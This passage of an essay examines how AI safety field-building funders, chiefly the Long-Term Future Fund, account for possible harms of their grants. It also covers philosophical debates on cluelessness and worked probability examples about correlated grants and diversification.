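Bergal claims only that most projects will be very good in expectation if thoughtful people who know the field well carry them out. A badly run project would not refute this, but a funder has to decide in advance who is thoughtful. Bergal adds that someone can doubt some kinds of field-building and support others. This makes it more useful to know which kinds of projects the critics had in mind, since a sceptical donor could then avoid only those.

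### The list of harmful grants

In 2023 a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said that the fund could not yet name its ten worst grants. The fund's next payout report refers readers to that discussion and sums it up by saying that the managers are "unable to provide strong assurances" that their work is not harmful. Neither that report nor the fund's closing announcement in 2026 contains a list of the worst grants. If the managers finished one, they do not seem to have published it.

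The fund had also promised to study the results of its grants, especially those that paid people to learn new skills. In 2023, a manager said quick internal checks had shown these grants to be useful, and hoped to share figures within a few months. The fund planned to use outside evaluators to reduce bias. The manager at first said the fund lacked long-term evidence because it had made such grants for only a year or two, but a reader found one from 2019.

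The managers sometimes looked back at individual grants. Zhang became less sure about the value of a $200,000 grant to the prediction market company Manifold, and reported what several later grantees had achieved. But *Review of past grants* objects that there were no reports on outcomes, and describes a $100,000 grant for a video game about AI safety that had left no trace online after almost two years. A game that nobody hears of wastes money but does little other harm. Still, a fund that does not publish the outcome of such a grant is unlikely to have a good public record of subtler effects.

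The same manager who made the admission doubted that anyone could be more than about 60% or 70% sure that a project aimed at the long-term future would turn out well. If each of the fund's 820 grants had a 70% chance of doing more good than harm, about 246 would have done more harm than good. Most of these harms would be tiny, and nobody could identify them all.

A fund could look for grants that did serious harm without investigating all 820. It could ask managers, rejected applicants and critics to nominate the worst grants, and then investigate those. A random sample would be a poor alternative, because if eight grants had done serious harm, a sample of 100 would miss all eight about one time in three.

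The successor fund's first quarterly report is due before the end of 2026. EA Funds has promised that these reports will assess impact and has asked readers to judge the new fund by them, but it did not say in its announcement whether the reports will cover harm.

### Reasons for publishing little

Privacy is the best-documented reason for leaving possible harm out of published grant rationales. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 Long-Term Future Fund grantees, whose grants totaled $1.41 million, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. Over the next eleven months, 13 more asked for no report and 25 asked for anonymity. Publication had been optional since 2021. The fund's managers also showed grantees what they had written before publishing it, which probably discouraged the managers from writing about people's faults.

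Habryka thought most people who asked for privacy did not want to be publicly linked to effective altruism or catastrophic risk work. Their requests are therefore a sign of reputational harm. Privacy is a good reason to withhold names, but not totals. A fund could report, for example, that it worried about capabilities work in 12 of 80 training grants, without identifying anyone. It can also ask an outsider to check a private grant, as the fund once did with a researcher at OpenAI.

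The Long-Term Future Fund was short of staff, which is a reasonable excuse for short explanations. It received about 35 applications a month in late 2021 and 90 a month in early 2023, and many of its managers worked part time. But one manager estimated that evaluating a typical $20,000 project took about ten hours. Spending another fifteen minutes per grant to write down the most likely harm would have added about 82 hours across the 327 grants in the 2022–23 report, or two weeks of one person's time.

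When Habryka recommended $22,000 for the Astral Codex Ten meetups, one worry was that funders would want organisers to recruit people for the funders' causes, while the members just wanted to meet others with similar interests. This could give organisers a reason to deceive the members. Habryka did not resolve this concern, partly because the grant was small. That was probably sensible for one grant, but a fund that makes hundreds of small grants could examine the harms of each type of grant once and apply the result to every grant of that type.

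Managers also argued that side effects are too complex to predict. One of them quickly listed eight ways a single grant for alignment research could backfire, such as by preventing a small disaster that would have frightened governments into acting. Benefits are also hard to predict, but funders still decide which ones are large enough to pay for. Parikh's discount for Conjecture shows that a manager can publish a number and admit that it is rough.

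Finally, explaining how a project could do harm may give somebody else the idea. Zhang withheld details of a $17,000 grant for research on weaknesses in the security of new biotechnology because the work carried risks of its own. This concern is a strong reason for secrecy about biological weapons but a weak one for most field-building, because people already know that AI companies hire good engineers.

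### Judgement without formal criteria

Donors have also criticised funders for relying too much on informal judgement. In 2023, a reader asked how often the Long-Term Future Fund's managers made a rough calculation before approving a grant. Parikh guessed that they did so explicitly for 5–20% of grants. Habryka had made such calculations for whole classes of grants, such as websites and independent research, and then used rules of thumb for individual cases. Another manager usually compared an application with a grant that was only just worth making. If the application cost three times as much, the manager asked whether three of the cheaper grants would do more good.

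These are reasonable shortcuts for small grants. But if the manager doesn't consider harm when imagining a grant that is barely worth making, the comparison will probably omit it too.

Townsend raised a similar concern about Longview, which had no clear measure of how much good a grant does and no fixed standard that a grant must meet. Longview replied that it makes few enough grants to rank them against each other, and that its staff should spend their time finding and investigating grants rather than updating a measure. It said it would reconsider if it made many more grants. Longview persuaded Townsend that this approach might be right.

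More formal criteria would not necessarily make funders pay more attention to harm. The Long-Term Future Fund scored its applications and set a minimum score for funding, yet half of the explanations in the table don't mention harm. Longview had no such score but nearly always discussed downsides in its private files. The Center for AI Safety's models are more formal than either and omit most of the side effects. A simple form that requires grantmakers to name the most likely harm and say what would change their minds may do more good than an elaborate formula that doesn't mention harm.

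Outside evaluators have not settled which approach works better. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), Giving What We Can recommended the Long-Term Future Fund as a top-rated fund, partly because of its strong applicants. It thought Longview's fund had better processes, but found no clear reason to prefer either fund and split its own money equally between them. Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, according to its *Effective Altruism Funds*.

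The Long-Term Future Fund explained in its closing announcement that a new team should not inherit its name, because its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. That dependence on individuals is also a reason to write down why a grant looked risky, so that successors can learn from the explanation after experienced managers leave.

Governments sometimes hire an outside firm to evaluate their grants. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), for example, appointed the research company Ipsos to evaluate its grants that helped small firms train their staff in AI skills. Ipsos began by recording a baseline for measuring later changes. But the aims stated in *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (DSIT, 2026) cover only how well the fund worked and what it did for small firms in one sector and their employees. An AI safety funder that hired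 an evaluator on the same terms would learn a lot about its fellows, but not about the charities and universities they had left.

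## Whether effects nobody has measured could reverse the verdict

Even a thorough outside evaluation would leave many effects of a fellowship unmeasured, because nobody can track everyone whom 120 fellows will ever hire, persuade or alienate. A funder therefore has to decide which unmeasured effects it can safely ignore, and whether the others could turn a good grant into a bad one.

### When a funder can ignore an effect

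Suppose a fellowship does 10 units of good through the research of the people it adds to AI safety and has a side effect worth x units, which may be negative. The side effect reverses the verdict only if x is below −10. An evaluator who is sure that x is between −8 and +8 can approve the grant without knowing whether the side effect is good or bad.

Whether an effect is small enough to ignore therefore depends on how much the grant is worth. A side effect of −3 wouldn't reverse the verdict on this fellowship, but it would on a grant worth 2. Small effects also add up. Five side effects of −3 each would make this fellowship harmful, even though any one of them alone would seem harmless.

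A funder can also ignore a large effect if it is equally likely to help or harm by the same amount. If x is equally likely to be +40 or −40, its expected value is zero and the fellowship is still worth 10 in expectation, although the side effect will determine whether the fellowship does good or harm. If x is instead equally likely to be +20 or −50, its expected value is −15, which is enough to reverse the verdict.

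An effect that is the same for every option doesn't change which option is best, but it can change whether a funder should support any of them. If two fellowships cost the same and send the same number of alumni to AI companies, the effect on those companies' reputations doesn't help a funder choose between them. Suppose the fellowships are worth 10 and 8 before side effects, and each has a side effect of −9. The first is still better, but the second now does net harm. If the side effect is −12, both do net harm, and the funder should support neither.

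### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two ways of not knowing what an action will lead to.

Simple cluelessness arises because even trivial choices have huge consequences that nobody can foresee. If MATS admits one applicant instead of another, a different person travels to Berkeley, delays strangers by a few seconds and so changes which children are later conceived. One of those children could become a dictator, but admitting the other applicant could lead to a dictator in the same way, and nothing makes either outcome more likely.

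The actual total of these effects is rarely zero. If a choice has n later effects, each independently and equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the average size of their total grows with the square root of n. With 10,000 effects, that average is about 80, in one direction or the other. The expected total is still zero, because for every way the effects could make things better, there is an equally plausible way they could make things worse by the same amount. Greaves concludes that people can ignore these effects when they decide what to do.

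The philosopher James Lenman objected to this kind of reasoning because it relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should consider two possibilities equally likely if they have no evidence favouring either. The principle contradicts itself when applied without limits. Somebody who knows nothing about a book's colour could divide the possibilities into red and not red and give red a probability of 50%, or divide them into ten colours and give red 10%. Greaves concedes that nobody knows how to state the right limits, but thinks coin flips and mirror-image stories are clearly within them.

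Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect an action's further effects to be good, specific reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes malaria bednets. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so the principle of indifference doesn't justify assigning each side a 50% probability.

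### Which side effects of field-building are which

Evaluators know that some side effects of field-building are harmful, but are mainly unsure how large the harms are. Scandals do damage, other charities suffer when they lose good staff, and extra capabilities researchers speed up AI. The harm from capabilities careers is well below the benefit even under the least favourable of MATS's break-even ratios.

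Most chance meetings between fellows are cases of simple cluelessness. This is less true of meetings at an event designed to introduce AI researchers to rich investors, because the event makes a particular kind of meeting more likely. Such meetings can lead to new AI companies, as one did with DeepMind.

The effect on AI companies' reputations is a better candidate for complex cluelessness. Safety-minded employees may make a company more careful, but the company can also point to them when it lobbies against a law. The net effect depends on how much managers listen to their staff and on what politicians believe. Safety research that makes AI more useful raises the same difficulty, as the dispute over RLHF shows. So do public warnings about AI, which brought people and money into safety research and may also have encouraged people to found AI companies.

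Reviewers can measure only some of the effects of community growth. They could grade old and new research to see whether its quality has fallen, but those grades would not show how a much larger movement will affect AI politics in ten years.

Some managers of the Long-Term Future Fund considered side effects too complex to predict. That is a good reason not to speculate about dictators, but it doesn't justify treating a company's reputation as having no effect. An evaluator who leaves an effect out of a calculation is in practice estimating it at zero, which may be a poor estimate when there are specific reasons to expect something else.

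Complex cluelessness may also be temporary. In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Richard Chappell (2026) distinguishes difficult questions from those on which nobody could form a reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigated. The reputation effect looks merely difficult. Hardly anybody has tried to measure it, but an experiment with legislative staff could capture part of it. It is much harder to imagine an experiment that would show how a fellowship affects the world in a thousand years.

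### A hundred grants that share an assumption

Linchuan Zhang, a Long-Term Future Fund manager, doubted that anyone could be more than about 60% or 70% sure that a project aimed at the long-term future would do more good than harm. Such a project usually depends on a long chain of assumptions. For example, a grantee may hope to persuade one senator to support one law, which then has to pass, work as intended and not make something else worse. Zhang called the percentages rough but expected that even ten years of further thought could not raise them much above 90%.

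A funder might hope that many slightly favourable bets add up to a safe one. Suppose it makes n grants, each worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Each grant has an expected value of 0.2 and a variance of 0.96. If ρ is the correlation between any two grants, then

chance of a positive total ≈ Φ(0.2n ÷ √(0.96n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a quantity following a bell curve is less than z standard deviations above its average. With 100 independent grants, the chance is about 98%. With a correlation of 0.3, it falls to about 64%, hardly better than the 60% for a single grant. More grants barely help, since even a million would leave the chance below 65%.

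A shared assumption can produce a correlation of this size. Suppose all 100 grants rely on the assumption that methods for controlling today's AI systems will lead to methods for much more powerful ones, and that this has a 64% chance of being true. Each grant has an 80% chance of doing good if the assumption is true and a 24% chance if it is false. The average chance is still about 60%, and the correlation is about 0.3. But the total is now almost certain to be positive if the assumption is true and negative if it is false, and making more grants of the same kind does not affect whether it is true.

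Zhang worried about this particularly in field-building. People offer several arguments for field-building, but if they are wrong about a few important things, almost all of these projects could help capabilities more than safety. Zhang's gut feeling was that the correlation between projects is high but not very close to 1. Nobody has measured it, and the figure of 0.3 is only an illustration.

One terrible grant could also cancel out all the good ones. Suppose the 100 grants are independent, but each has a 0.2% chance of doing 100 units of harm instead of its usual result. The total still has about an 80% chance of being positive, but its expected value falls from 20 units to about zero. A funder can therefore be fairly confident that its grants will do more good than harm and still have no reason to make them.

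### When no single probability seems right

Zhang put a number on these doubts. Some philosophers think the evidence in such cases doesn't justify any single number, and that people should use a set of probabilities instead. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, argue that such a set describes deep uncertainty better than a precise but more or less made-up figure.

Suppose the fellowship from the earlier example, which does 10 units of good through research, also has an effect on AI companies' reputations worth either +40 or −40. If the evidence shows only that the chance of this effect being harmful is between 30% and 70%, the fellowship's expected value is between −6 and +26. Under the maximality rule, which Andreas Mogensen discusses in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), an option is permissible unless some alternative is better at every probability in that range.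 Neither making the grant nor refusing it is better at every probability, so the funder may do either.

One more unit of research from the fellowship wouldn't settle whether to make the grant, because the range of expected values would be −5 to +27, which still includes zero. If the funder were indifferent between making the grant and not making it, that extra unit would be enough to decide in its favor. Better evidence would help more than a slightly better fellowship. If a study narrowed the chance of harm to between 30% and 60%, the expected value would lie between +2 and +26, and the funder should make the grant.

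Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also titled *Cluelessness*, argues that no such study is enough if a funder cares equally about everyone who will ever be affected. To prefer one action on those grounds, the funder needs reason to expect that an ideal version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would prefer it too. DiGiovanni thinks people know far too little about the possible consequences to expect this of any action. People haven't thought of many of these consequences, and past discoveries have repeatedly made ideas that had seemed good look bad, with early warnings about AI among DiGiovanni's examples.

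One proposed response to unmeasured effects is to help people with good values gain skill and influence, so that they can make better decisions later. This is close to the basic case for field-building. DiGiovanni replies that building a movement can also draw attention to powerful AI and have other unintended effects, so it isn't clear that people with good values would end up with more influence. This is a serious objection to mass publicity, but it seems weaker against a small programme for people who already work on safety, though DiGiovanni also doubts quieter strategies.

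Greaves and the philosopher Will MacAskill accept that the evidence is uncertain but don't think the uncertainty is this wide. Kollin and colleagues quote them doubting that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves only one life per $100,000. Kollin and colleagues call this overconfident because efforts to prevent a catastrophe can backfire. For example, warning about a danger can show malicious people how to cause it.

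### Whether the argument would rule out all action

Critics often object that arguments like DiGiovanni's would make every decision impossible. In a 2019 comment on Mogensen's paper, Halstead thought the same reasoning would apply to ordinary self-interest, yet still intended to look before crossing the road. Halstead also thought people should always use precise probabilities.

DiGiovanni answers that people understand roads well and learn quickly from mistakes. Funders of field-building get feedback about careers within a year or two, but they get little on whether those careers make AI safer, and none on the distant future. They can therefore be much more confident that a fellowship produces safety researchers than that those researchers make the world better.

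Chappell compares cluelessness to radical scepticism, such as doubting that the past is any guide to the future. Nobody can prove the sceptic wrong, but people can reasonably keep believing what seems most credible. For example, Chappell is more confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad than that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true. Chappell also suggests that actions with good visible effects are more likely to be good than bad in the long run.

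A commenter replied by imagining an equally thoughtful person who judges that a nuclear war would be good overall, perhaps because the survivors would become more careful, and saw no reason to trust Chappell's judgement over that person's. Chappell answered that every judgement eventually relies on something that others can dispute. The commenter objected that experience has tested some judgements much better than others. People who are wrong about jumping off cliffs die, so there is good reason to trust common sense about cliffs, but nothing similar has corrected people's opinions about the distant future.

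Even if Chappell is right, the suggested link between visible and long-run effects gives field-building only limited support. Anyone can recognise that saving a life with a bednet is a benefit. A fellowship's visible result is mostly that some people change jobs, and a sceptical donor wants to know, among other things, whether that is good.

The argument also doesn't rule out any option, since cluelessness makes more options permissible under the maximality rule. DiGiovanni adds that people can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion. In the comments on DiGiovanni's summary, one reader concluded that cluelessness makes no practical difference, because people who can't justify any action may as well do what they had already planned. Another replied that it makes little sense to insist on a plan after the reasons for it have failed. This reply matters most to donors who would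 be almost as happy to fund malaria nets, which have other reasons in their favour.

A competition for the best criticism of DiGiovanni's argument attracted 76 essays. According to *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026), the entries did not significantly change the judges' minds. The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, a co-author of *Bracketing Cluelessness*. All three had written in support of taking cluelessness seriously, so the result is weak evidence that the critics are wrong.

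### What a funder can do

A funder who accepts Chappell's view can act on its best estimate. It should fund the fellowship if it thinks the reputation effect is equally likely to be +40 or −40, but not if it thinks harm is more than 62.5% likely. Publishing its estimate of the probability of harm would at least let critics see where they disagree.

Funders who distrust a single estimate can use a graded one. Magnus Vinding's essay *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) objects that under the maximality rule, a single probability assignment that doesn't support a clear preference is enough to remove it. One of Vinding's formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The fellowship's range of −6 to +26 has a midpoint of 10 and a half-width of 16. Compared with doing nothing, which is valued at zero, the fellowship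 scores 10/16, or about 0.6. A score above 1 would mean that every value in the range was positive. But the score depends heavily on the ends of the range, and one of the competition's judges doubted that anyone could say where those are.

Diversifying across worldviews reduces the risk from a shared mistake. The table divides the 100 grants into equal groups that rely on unrelated assumptions, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group.

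| Groups with unrelated assumptions | Grants in each group | Chance of a positive total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 64% |
| 2 | 50 | 70% |
| 5 | 20 | 78% |
| 10 | 10 | 86% |

The expected total is 20 in every row, so diversification helps only funders who particularly want to avoid doing net harm, and only if they have other worldviews that are nearly as promising. If half of the grants moved to a worldview on which each grant had a 55% chance of doing good instead of 60%, the expected total would fall to 15, and the chance of a positive total would be only 65%. A funder with two equally plausible worldviews should probably support both, but it has little reason to fund ideas it thinks are much worse.

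A funder can also favour projects that can't do much harm. A funder who is sure that a project's side effects can't be worse than −8 doesn't need to resolve any philosophical dispute before making a grant worth 10. This works well for a reading group or a small course. It is harder for projects meant to influence governments or leading AI companies, because the influence that makes them valuable also makes their mistakes more harmful. Zhang thought that somebody willing to give up more than 99.9% of the expected benefit might find a robustly good project somewhat more easily. With a loss of 99.9%, $1 million would do about as much good as $1,000 spent less cautiously.

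A funder can also withhold judgement about the effects it can't weigh and decide based on the others. Kollin and colleagues develop formal versions of this approach, which they call bracketing, and argue that it favours helping people in the near future. For field-building, bracketing could give more weight to the vaccinations lost when an organiser retrains than to any benefit to distant generations. It wouldn't necessarily rule out AI safety, because dangerous AI could also harm people alive today. But the funder would still need reason to think the fellowship makes such harm less likely.

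A funder can also withhold judgement without withholding money. If it waits, it may learn something useful or miss the years when safety research would have helped most. Waiting is easier to justify if the funder is investigating an assumption that many of its grants share. In the example with the 64% assumption, the 100 grants have an expected total of about 20. If the funder could first find out whether the assumption was true, and made the grants only if it was, the expected total would rise to about 38. A certain answer would be worth having even if it cost as much as 48 of the grants. Real research would be much less conclusive, but also far cheaper.
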